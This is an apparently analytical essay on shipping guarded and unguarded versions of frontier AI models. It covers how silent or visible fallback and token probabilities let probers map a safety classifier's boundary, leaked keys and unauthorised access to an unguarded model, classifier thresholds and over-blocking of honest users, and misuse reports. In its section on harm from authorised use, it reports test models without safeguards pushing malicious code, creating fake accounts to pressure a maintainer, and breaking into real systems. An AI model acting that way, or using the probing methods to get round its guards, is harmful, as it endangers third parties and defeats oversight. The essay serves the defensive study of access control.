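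Not telling users which model is answering slows probing but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the full model succeeds at 80% of some kind of task and the weakened model at 60%. Someone who thinks either model is equally likely to be answering learns about 0.035 bits on average from one success or failure, while a notice would settle the question at once. They would need about 80 attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

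People with the unguarded version can run the same tasks on it to see how well the full model does. Silent fallback therefore makes the unguarded version more useful to an attacker, whereas a visible notice of the fallback gives everyone the same information.

A silent safeguard hides more in AI development than in cybersecurity, because an attacker can run an exploit and see at once whether it works, while someone planning a large training run might need days of expensive computation to discover that the advice was poor.

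Other signs can reveal a silent switch. According to *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a user of GPT-5.3-Codex noticed in February that it had become slower and felt different. The user checked the software's logs and found the name of an older model, GPT-5.2. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user quotes the company's plan to notify people whom its cyber checks had rerouted. Early prototypes of Anthropic's silent safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures.

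Visible fallback is the better choice for a pair. Silent fallback misleads honest users from the start, and it hides the boundary only until someone reads the logs or runs enough tests. But a developer that chooses visible fallback has to assume people will look for the boundary, and needs a wide margin and monitoring across requests.

### Token probabilities

An observer who can see the probability that a model gives every token in its vocabulary at each step learns much more from each request than from the text alone. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far two versions differ at one step:

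D = Σ P(v) log₂( P(v) / Q(v) )

Here P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the two versions give token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is zero if P(v) = Q(v) for every token. In a simplified example, the only choices are to refuse or comply, and one version refuses 95% of the time and the other 5%. D is then 0.95 log₂ 19 + 0.05 log₂(1/19), or about 3.8 bits.

*Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) found that the difference between aligned and unaligned versions of open Llama models could be used to undo some of the alignment. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) found that alignment changes probabilities across the whole vocabulary, including preferences about style and structure, and not just for forbidden words. That study compared an unaligned Llama 3.1 model with an aligned Llama 3 model, so the change of release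 may explain part of the difference.

Developers can also use such comparisons for defence. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses them to identify the tokens that an aligned model relies on most for safe answers, aiming to preserve its safety during fine-tuning.

These experiments are weak evidence of how much a commercial pair would leak. The researchers could run both models themselves, and the two later studies used base models as the unaligned version, whereas a commercial unguarded version still has much of its refusal training. A developer can also hide the models' probabilities by returning only text. Someone would then have to repeat the same request about 10,000 times to estimate a single 1% probability with a standard error of a tenth of a percentage point.

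Fable and Mythos should give the same probabilities for the same input and settings, because they have the same weights. Anthropic's silent safeguard was an exception, since it changed how the model processed flagged requests.

### Weights

Someone with the weights of two separately trained versions could measure the difference directly:

ΔW = W(unguarded) − W(guarded)

Comparing the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber would show how much the extra training changed each weight. It would not isolate the changes to the guard, because the training also changed the model's skills. OpenAI's announcement compares how the two models behave but does not report how much their weights differ.

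Anyone who could compare the two versions would already have the unguarded weights, so the comparison would give them little immediate capability. It might save them some work if they later obtained only the public weights of a similar model. This is plausible because refusal in small open models depends largely on a single internal direction, but nobody appears to have demonstrated it on a commercial pair of models.

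ΔW is zero for Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the current versions are still the same underlying model. Comparing their weights would therefore reveal nothing, but a thief who stole either version's weights would already have the unguarded model.

When two versions share weights, comparing their text shows more precisely why they differ. If Sol declines a request and GPT-5.6-Cyber complies, the cause could be the outside safeguards or the extra training. Fable and Mythos share weights, so if they consistently respond differently to the same input, the cause must be outside the weights, most likely the classifiers.

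### Comparison as an audit

Auditors can use the same precision to measure how much the safeguards hinder honest users. When Fable 5 launched, outside testers had no access to Mythos 5, so some compared Fable's scores with and without its fallback model.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports two scores that the testing company Vals AI obtained on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. If both scores come from the same run, anyone can calculate from them, without querying the model, that the safeguards stopped Fable from answering at least 37.6% of the questions.

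Auditors also have to know which model answered. Claude Code recorded each switch between models in a separate log event, not in the answer, so anyone who didn't check the logs could mistake Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's.

The cyber classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July let outside testers compare two guard settings. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a coding score about ten points lower than in June, with almost all the loss in debugging from production data. Results on professional-services tasks barely changed. Mercor attributes the loss to the classifier, which is probably right. A count of the tasks that went to Opus 4.8 would help confirm it.

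Published audits also give probers some information, since Mercor's results show which kind of work the new classifier interrupts most. A developer could limit what probers learn by letting auditors run the same tasks on both versions and publish the average losses, but not the individual requests the guard blocked.

Some auditors will not share their questions even with the developer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept its private questions for 30 days. Anthropic could exempt such auditors from retention, but it could not then search their past traffic for signs of probing.

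## Keeping the unguarded version in the right hands

Someone who gets hold of the unguarded version doesn't have to defeat the public version's guard. Even if they only use it to make a website, they could ask for anything a vetted customer can get, so the recovered share could be as high as 1. The risk depends on the number of people who can reach the model, which is far larger than the number of approved organisations.

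Some of a developer's staff can use internal versions of a model, and a few can handle the weights. Contractors test models and rate their answers. Vetted customers connect through accounts or API keys, which identify an account to the developer's servers. Anyone at the customer who has the key can use the model. Some customers go through a cloud company, which runs the model on its own machines. Government testers may have access too. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem*, the company gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to testing bodies in the United States and Britain. Outsiders can steal a key from any of these people, or the weights from a machine that holds them.

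Anthropic first approved about 40 companies to use Claude Mythos Preview. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people probably had access through those companies and that a leak was "bound to happen" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*).

### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. A handful of people in a private online forum began using the model without permission that same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on April 21. Bloomberg based its report on documents and a person familiar with the matter. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access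 to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

The group used a Discord channel for finding out about unreleased AI models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used what they knew of Anthropic's earlier practices to guess where the model was hosted. Quiroz-Gutierrez traces some of that knowledge to data that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models.

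The group used Mythos Preview regularly and still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so the access lasted at least about two weeks. They reportedly carried out no cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they asked only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid being noticed by Anthropic. A classifier for harmful requests would have had nothing to flag. To catch a group like this, a developer has to detect unauthorized use even when the requests are harmless.

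At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that vendor.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, as summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), probably describes the same incident. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key. The flaw was open for several weeks, and for about two weeks it exposed Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The contractors did not take any weights or reach customer data. The dates and the vendor connection fit Bloomberg's story, but The Next Web does not link the two accounts.

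Anthropic learned about the access from a tip rather than its own monitoring, and contained it within 90 minutes. Nearly all the exposure therefore came in the weeks before the tip.

Shipping two versions did not cause this incident, because Mythos Preview had no guarded version. In early June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it still had not developed the safeguards needed for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Fable 5 came out about a week later. A public version might even have made the incident less likely, since people who were curious about a new model and wanted to make websites with it could have used that version instead.

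### Eleven months without filters

The August report also disclosed a much larger gap. Anthropic pays people to talk to its models and give feedback on the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any of the platforms it used for this work. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and also stopped the system from recording what it would have flagged. In effect, Anthropic had unintentionally given these contractors a version that was unguarded on biology.

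Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic admits that many of them could not have screened out even attackers in the lower of its chemical and biological threat categories. It also thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

To check whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent in those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these, and 378 came from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use.

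This is good evidence that nothing terrible happened, although it relies on one model to pick the right conversations out of 133 million exchanges. But Anthropic now thinks its controls are more likely to have other gaps it doesn't know about. It had not considered the feedback platforms in its previous Risk Report, in February, and has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

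Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that hidden gaps are the main worry. His biggest worry about the stolen key is that someone used it to copy the model's abilities. He thinks its use for biological weapons is unlikely.

### Stolen keys

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole one company's AI keys from its software suppliers. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. One of the operators also ran a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for credentials left in their code.

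None of these attacks used Fable or Mythos. But the thieves took whatever keys they found, and a supplier that stores its customers' keys badly would lose a Mythos key just as easily. The victim's only mistake was trusting a supplier, and a developer vetting a customer can't easily check that customer's suppliers.

### Stolen weights

A stolen access key works only until the developer cancels it, and the developer can see what the thief asks for. Someone who steals the weights can keep using the model indefinitely and in private.

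Weights are harder to steal than a key, partly because a key is short enough to read out over the phone and weights are very large files. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a security standard, ASL-3, under which two people have to authorise access to the weights and the company limits how fast data can leave its systems. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and a thief can send out 1 megabyte per second without setting off an alarm. The theft would take about 23 days.

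Zvi criticises Anthropic for still protecting its weights only to this standard, which does not cover attacks by nation-states. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that a determined state attacker could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's unguarded biological capability. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which theft of a model's weights should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

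Releasing a public version with the same weights makes Mythos easier to steal. A public model has to run on many more machines than one for a few hundred organisations, and a thief could take Mythos from any of them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the cloud companies that offer the public version.

Two incidents in October 2026 involved AI companies' internal security, but neither produced evidence of stolen weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026), researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. Someone could use such details to trick a vetted customer into giving up a password, so an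 intrusion can matter even if it doesn't reach the weights.

The other incident involved an insider. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026) reports the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

### Harm from authorised use

Even if only the right people use the unguarded version, the model can do damage while it works for them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and deliberately gave it access to the internet. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

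The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario, and telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make attacks less frequent. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, the original test consisted of 122 runs across several models, and in ten of them a model acted on the real world, 19 times in all.

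Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models without cyber safeguards broke into real computer systems. An outside company had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the models internet access. According to Zvi, models had this access 141,006 times, so they broke in about once every 47,000 times.

Nobody knows how often this would happen in a customer's ordinary work, and the two rates come from very different tasks. But even at the lower rate, a security company that ran 1,000 similar sessions a day could expect a break-in about every seven weeks. Keeping the model off the live internet would prevent this if the test environment were set up correctly, but checking the company's identity would not.

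### The odds with 200 organisations

Anthropic added 150 organisations to its Mythos programme in June, which brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). If n organisations each have a chance p of being compromised in a year, and these chances are independent, then:

chance that at least one is compromised = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

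The values of p below are for illustration only, because nobody has measured the real one.

| Organisations with access | If each has a 1% chance per year | If each has a 0.1% chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If a developer has 200 customer organisations, each with a 1% yearly risk of compromise, it should expect about two compromises a year. To keep the yearly chance of any compromise below 5%, each organisation's risk would have to be about 1 in 3,900. If 100 people at each organisation used the model, each person's yearly risk could be only about 1 in 390,000.

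The assumption of independence leaves out shared weaknesses. Suppose the entire 1% risk came from one software supplier that all 200 organisations used. The chance of any compromise would be 1% instead of 87%, but all 200 would be compromised at once. The expected number of compromised organisations is two in both cases, so a much lower chance of any compromise doesn't necessarily mean less damage on average.

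Organisations also differ in how well they protect themselves. If 190 of them had a 0.1% risk and the other ten had an 18% risk, the average would still be about 1%, but the chance of at least one compromise would be 89%. Removing the ten weakest would cut that chance to 17%. Attackers also look for weak targets, so a few careless customers may account for even more of the risk.

The formula also treats all compromises alike, regardless of how long they last. Two compromises a year give outsiders 28 days of access if each goes unnoticed for two weeks, but at most two days if the developer notices each one within a day.

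The formula counts only customers, and its biggest omission may be the developer's own contractors. In April, both the stolen key and the missing biology filters involved people who worked for Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic could have vetted its customers perfectly and still had both problems.

### Comparing the controls

OpenAI and Anthropic started with different ideas about whom to let in. In April, OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It checked individuals' identities automatically, as banks do with new customers, and then blocked less of their security work. People who provided more evidence that they were defenders could apply for higher tiers, and the top tiers included access to GPT-5.4-Cyber.

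Anthropic instead chose a small group of partners. Glasswing began with 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and about 40 other organisations. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's system. In September, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covered certain Opus and Sonnet models, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November, security teams could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the same programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Researchers can apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government.

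Someone who passes an identity check may still misuse their access. The contractor in the Discord group would probably have passed one. The check still helps, because a person who has given their real name has more to lose and can't easily come back under another one. A developer that approves an organisation also relies on it to decide which of its employees can use the model.

Giving each organisation unguarded access to only one field limits what a single compromise can expose. Suppose 150 of the 200 organisations had access to cybersecurity and 50 to biology. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon would have only 50 organisations to try. At a 1% yearly risk each, the chance of a compromise that exposed biology would fall from 87% to 39% a year. The feedback platforms had no such separation, because one setting switched off the biology classifiers for everybody.

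#### Data retention

Anthropic keeps all traffic from Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It introduced this rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

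Stored traffic can show what a thief got, though it doesn't prevent the theft. A 30-day retention period would cover the two weeks of the Mythos Preview incident and the three weeks of the stolen key incident, but not a gap like the eleven months on the feedback platforms. Anthropic could review those eleven months only because it still had the transcripts. With a 30-day limit, it would have lost about ten months of them.

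Some customers do not want the developer to keep their data, and a bank or hospital can have good reasons for this. For them, Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keep the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated monitoring still runs on these records, but by default the customer's staff do any human review. This protects privacy, but a dishonest employee might be reviewing their own conversations or a friend's.

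The interim arrangement is weaker. Until the new system is available, eligible Cyber Verification Program customers can use Mythos 5.2 without Anthropic keeping any of their data, if they already have an agreement to that effect. If someone stole a key from one of them, Anthropic would have no stored conversations to search. OpenAI was more cautious in April, when it warned that its permissive models might come with limits for customers whose use it can't see. It had the same concern about customers who reach its models through other companies' platforms.

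The table compares how much each control helps with the four kinds of incident.

| Control | Approved person misuses access | Stolen key | Stolen weights | Model does damage itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and tiers | Deter people who have something to lose | Little help once the thief has the key | No help | No help |
| One field at a time | Limits misuse to that field | Limits the thief to that field | No help if the versions share weights | Little help within the open field |
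| 30-day retention | Helps to find it and see what leaked | Helps to find it and see what leaked | No help, because the thief runs the model elsewhere | Helps to work out what happened |
| Weight security | No help | No help | The main defence | No help |

### Who should get access

Wybitul (2025) makes the general argument for vetting in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. A system that receives only the text of a request must treat a defender and an attacker alike if they send the same words. It will therefore refuse some honest people and help some dishonest ones, and a better classifier can't fix this, because the information it needs is not in the text. Wybitul proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and releasing an answer only to users whose verified credentials match its category. The proposal is conceptual and leaves open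 how to verify the credentials.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because vetting makes mistakes too. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and ten of them are attackers. If vetting turns away 95% of the attackers and 10% of the honest applicants, attackers fall from 1 in 1,000 applicants to about 1 in 18,000 of the people admitted. But vetting would also turn away about 1,000 honest people to keep out nine or ten attackers. Many of those honest people would probably be freelancers, volunteers who maintain open-source software, or people in countries whose documents are hard to check. Relying on credentials such as a job at a well-known institution would make this worse.

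Vetting also gives power to whoever does it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. The developers earn money from the access they grant, so they have a reason to favour large customers.

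OpenAI has taken this objection seriously. It argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wants clear, objective criteria that software can increasingly apply. This would make decisions more predictable and harder to influence by lobbying. But OpenAI would still write the criteria, and it first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted users. As part of its answer, Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits with Glasswing and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. This helps with the cost but doesn't address who gets access.

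The US government also has a say in who gets access. It approved a list of organisations for Mythos, and its export-control order in June temporarily cut off every user. Defenders outside the United States therefore depend on decisions by a foreign company and a foreign government, neither of which answers to them.

Admitting more customers may be fairer, but each one gives attackers another way in. The table of odds suggests that the security of each customer matters more than the number of customers. With 200 organisations at a 0.1% risk each, the chance of a compromise is 18%, less than half the 39% for 50 organisations at 1% each. A developer could admit many more defenders if it required all of them to protect their keys well and report problems quickly.

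Small organisations would find such requirements hardest to meet. They might do better with a product that uses the unguarded version for them, such as Anthropic's Claude Security. It runs on Mythos 5.2, scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. If the product does only that, someone who stole an account could scan code with it but couldn't converse freely with Mythos.

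## Running the two versions after release

Anthropic changed the guard on Fable at least four times between July and November 2026. It tightened the guard once, after Amazon's researchers got past it, and spent most of the remaining effort on reducing how often the guard blocked harmless work. A developer that ships both versions has to keep doing this work for as long as it offers them, and needs staff for it. In the month before the June launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

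After launch, the developer watches for misuse, collects reports of jailbreaks, and rates them by severity. It retrains the classifiers to block the serious ones and measures how many harmless requests the new version blocks. Then it tries to block fewer harmless requests without letting the old jailbreaks work again.

### Watching and responding

A classifier evaluates one conversation at a time, so it can miss an attack spread over many. According to Anthropic, when Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 this way, the testers never showed the model the target or the overall aim. The safeguards did block the requests that stated the aim. A stricter classifier could stop the other requests only by also blocking ordinary repairs and explanations. The developer can then detect the attack only by reviewing the account's stored traffic and noticing that the requests are related.

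The other main source is outside reports of cyber jailbreaks, which Anthropic takes through HackerOne, a platform where researchers submit security flaws. Anthropic rates each report on its draft severity scale, and can raise the rating if the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes much worse when combined with another that is still open. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple banks or power grids, Anthropic promises to start deploying provisional defences as soon as it confirms the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

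### How the safety margin works

A classifier scores how harmful each request looks, and the developer chooses the threshold at which blocking starts. A low threshold creates the safety margin because it also blocks requests that are probably harmless.

Suppose a classifier gives a request to write an exploit a score of 90 out of 100, and a request to analyse malware a score of 40. A disguise lowers the exploit request's score to 60. With the threshold at 70, the disguised request gets through. With the threshold at 30, the classifier blocks it, but also blocks the malware analysis, which Anthropic counts as benign defensive work. The lower threshold therefore protects against disguises that lower the score a little, but not against one that lowers it to the level of ordinary coding.

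Harmful users are rare, which makes the margin expensive. The number of harmless users blocked for each harmful one is:

harmless blocked per harmful blocked = f × (1 − h) / (c × h)

This example assumes that the share of users who are harmful (h) is 1 in 10,000, that the classifier catches 97% of them (c), and that it blocks 1% of harmless users by mistake (f). None of these figures comes from a developer. Among a million users, the classifier would block 97 harmful users and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 103 harmless users for each harmful one.

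The next table keeps the same assumed share of harmful users and varies the threshold. The catch rates and error rates are again assumptions.

| Margin | Harmful users blocked, out of 100 | Harmless users blocked, out of 999,900 | Harmless blocked for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90 | about 5,000 | 56 |
| Medium | 97 | about 10,000 | 103 |
| Wide | 99 | about 50,000 | 505 |

The averages in the last column understate how many more harmless users a wider margin blocks for each extra harmful user it stops. Going from medium to wide stops two more harmful users and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones, or 20,000 for each. That can still be worthwhile. If a wrongly blocked user loses a dollar's worth of time, stopping each extra harmful user costs $20,000, far less than the damage from a serious breach. But most people who ask for something harmful never carry out a serious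 breach, and the cost rises tenfold if only 1 user in 100,000 is harmful.

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions. Even if 1 session in 1,000 had been harmful, which is probably a large overestimate, and the safeguards had caught every one, about 98% of interrupted sessions would have been harmless.

Not all of those count as false alarms by Anthropic's definition. Its September system card uses "false positives" for uses that the classifier is not intended to block. A security tester with a client's permission to attack its network is harmless, but Fable's rules require blocking the work, so the block counts as correct. A developer could therefore reduce its false alarms to zero and still turn away many honest professionals.

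### Four updates in five months

The table lists the main changes to Fable's guard and the effects Anthropic reported. The percentages have different baselines, so they do not form a single series.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect | What Anthropic measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 | Extra cyber classifier | Over 99% of cases blocked | The one technique in Amazon's report |
| August 7 | Rewritten biology classifier | About 85% fewer switches to a weaker model | Biology requests across its products |
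| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users | Expected use, compared with Fable 5 |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks | Early testing on claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, compared with Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic trained the July classifier in about two weeks, while Fable was offline. It expected the model's answers in the small fraction of cases that still got through to lack the detail an attacker would need. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in false alarms on coding and debugging. That figure matters more to most customers than how well the classifier blocks Amazon's technique, which very few of them would ever have tried. The best outside estimate is Mercor's, which put the loss at about ten points on a coding test.

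Narrowing the broad biology guard took longer, and the rewritten classifier arrived two months after launch. A developer needs only examples of a technique to tighten a guard against it, but before loosening a guard it has to check that everything dangerous still triggers the classifier. Biology has many cases near the border between safe and dangerous. Anthropic's examples include live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

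After the update, Fable could explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and give clinicians more help. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. The 85% is the drop in how often Fable switched models. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't give the share of such requests caught before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier catches less than the old one.

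In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gave the same figure, reporting that medical and biology questions would get 85% fewer interventions with the new release. But the system card says Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so the figure most likely refers to the August improvement, not a second one.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) breaks down the 55% drop in blocks that Anthropic reported in November. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. For these to average 55%, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks in the two fields must have been for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the guard is as robust as before.

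If the successive reductions multiply, Fable 5.2 blocks biology requests about 9% as often as Fable 5 did at launch (0.15 × 0.60), and cyber requests about 16% as often (0.40 × 0.40). These figures are rough because the measurements covered different products and users.

### What a fall in blocks can mean

A developer can reduce blocks by making the classifier more accurate, allowing more kinds of work, or shrinking the margin. Only greater accuracy does this without weakening security. Blocks can also fall because users learn what the guard stops and take that work elsewhere.

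Fable 5.1 combined several of these changes. Anthropic began to let everyone look for flaws in source code, and this rule change removed some blocks. The classifier also became better at recognising defensive work. But Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model had become more dangerous. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 98.0% of attempts on the Firefox test, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5, so a request the classifier missed could give away more. The wider margin helps explain why Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

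Anthropic measured false alarms on defensive coding sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but people may use Fable for different work. A sample of cyber-related traffic also contains few sessions on unrelated subjects such as physics, where a cyber classifier sometimes fires by mistake.

The gap of about five points between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 shows that second kind of error. Anthropic ran each task 15 times on Fable and ten times on Mythos. If blocked tasks scored zero and were of average difficulty, the classifiers would have had to block about 8% of the work, or between five and six of the 66 tasks, to produce the five-point gap. They would have had to block more if a fallback model completed some of the blocked tasks.

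Mythos 5.1 was 8.6 points ahead of Opus 5, which scored 52.3%, so the guard removed about 60% of the advantage a customer would otherwise get from choosing Fable 5.1 over Opus 5. In the June pair, Mythos 5 scored 45% on the same test and Fable 5 scored 42%. The errors are too large to show that the guard lowered scores more in the 5.1 pair than in the June pair. The results do suggest that improvements on defensive coding had not yet eliminated the loss on other subjects, although the safeguards Fable 5.1 launched with may be more precise than those in the test. No comparable pair of scores seems to be available for Fable 5.2.

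Some harmless tasks resemble attacks. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation, without reverse-engineering tools. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% fallback rate for Fable 5 on this benchmark. Attackers often work on compiled programs too, so a classifier that detects such work would have trouble distinguishing the benchmark from an attack.

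An independent test avoids having to judge which traffic is harmless by using plainly harmless questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, to Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the control. Every refusal by the classifier counts as a false alarm. Its author warns that the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and can change while the model stays the same, so the measured rates may soon be out of date. A developer could publish a version number for each classifier and the date of every change, so that outside testers could tell whether a lower score came from the model or the classifier.

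### Enforcement by account and users' complaints

OpenAI relies more on the record of the whole account when it suspends access or makes GPT-6 Astra refuse more readily.

Counting flags over time makes a noisy classifier more useful. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of an ordinary programmer's requests and flags 1% of an attacker's, and each sends 1,000 requests a month, the programmer would average one flag a month and the attacker ten. If OpenAI acted against any account with at least five flags in a month, it would act against the attacker in about 97% of months and the programmer in about 0.4%.

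The method has two weaknesses. An attacker who spreads the same requests over ten accounts gets about one flag on each and looks like ten ordinary programmers. And a security professional whose honest work also triggers the classifier 1% of the time is as likely to lose access as the attacker. OpenAI can fix the second problem by verifying professionals and relaxing the safeguards for them. Until a professional is verified, a mistake harms them more than it would on Fable, where a false alarm usually means a weaker answer to one request.

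Users of both companies' models have complained. In February, a user of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex learned of a switch to an older model only by checking the software's logs. Fable's users get a notice, and they mostly complain about how often they see it. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. paddo cites a member of Anthropic's verification programme who wrote on Hacker News that Fable 5.1 was still unusable for detection engineering, the work of writing rules that spot attacks.

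These individual reports can't show how common the problem is, but they point to a drawback that block rates don't measure. Defenders who move to another company's model lose Fable's help, and their leaving does nothing to hinder attackers.

### Misuse since the launch

The best public evidence from real use is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The attackers used Anthropic's less capable lines, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Across all seven kinds of misuse in the report, including scams, surveillance and biology, the only case on a Fable or Mythos-class model was Zhipu's distillation attempt. The report therefore doesn't support the suspicion, voiced by unnamed sources in June, that a China-linked group had used the bypass of Fable 5.

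Attackers used the other models in serious operations. A group whose work resembles that of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. In another attack, they used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

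Anthropic suggests that its safeguards explain the absence of Fable. Zhipu's staff gave up on Fable and chose models whose safeguards they judged weaker, which supports this explanation. The outside testers also found the safeguards hard to defeat. But Zhipu is a single case, and it wanted hacking solutions as training data rather than to break into a system.

Easier alternatives probably explain at least as much, since the attackers were already succeeding with models that had weaker guards. Anthropic argues that AI currently adds more risk by making whole operations faster and broader than by producing exploits at scale. Mythos 5 is furthest ahead in producing exploits, so many attackers may have had little use for the capability that Fable's guard withholds. If so, few people with a strong motive to bypass the guard have tried yet.

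The period was also short. Fable 5 was available for four days in June and throughout July and August, about 66 of the 274 days that the report covers. Suppose the report had 20 cyber cases, spread evenly over the period, and attackers sent 10% of their work to Fable whenever it was available. The expected number of Fable cases would be:

20 × (66 / 274) × 0.10 ≈ 0.5

With an expected number that low, a report would contain no Fable cases about 62% of the time, even if the guard did nothing. If attackers had sent half their work to Fable, the expected number would be 2.4 and the chance of none about 9%. The absence of Fable cases is therefore informative about the guard only if attackers strongly preferred the best model, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether they did.

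Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed. Anthropic learned of the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview from a tip. An attacker who split a task into permitted requests would leave a record that looks like defensive work. A harmful request sent to Fable but answered by Opus 4.8 might also be recorded as misuse of Opus.

A developer can estimate how much it misses if it has two independent ways of finding misuse:

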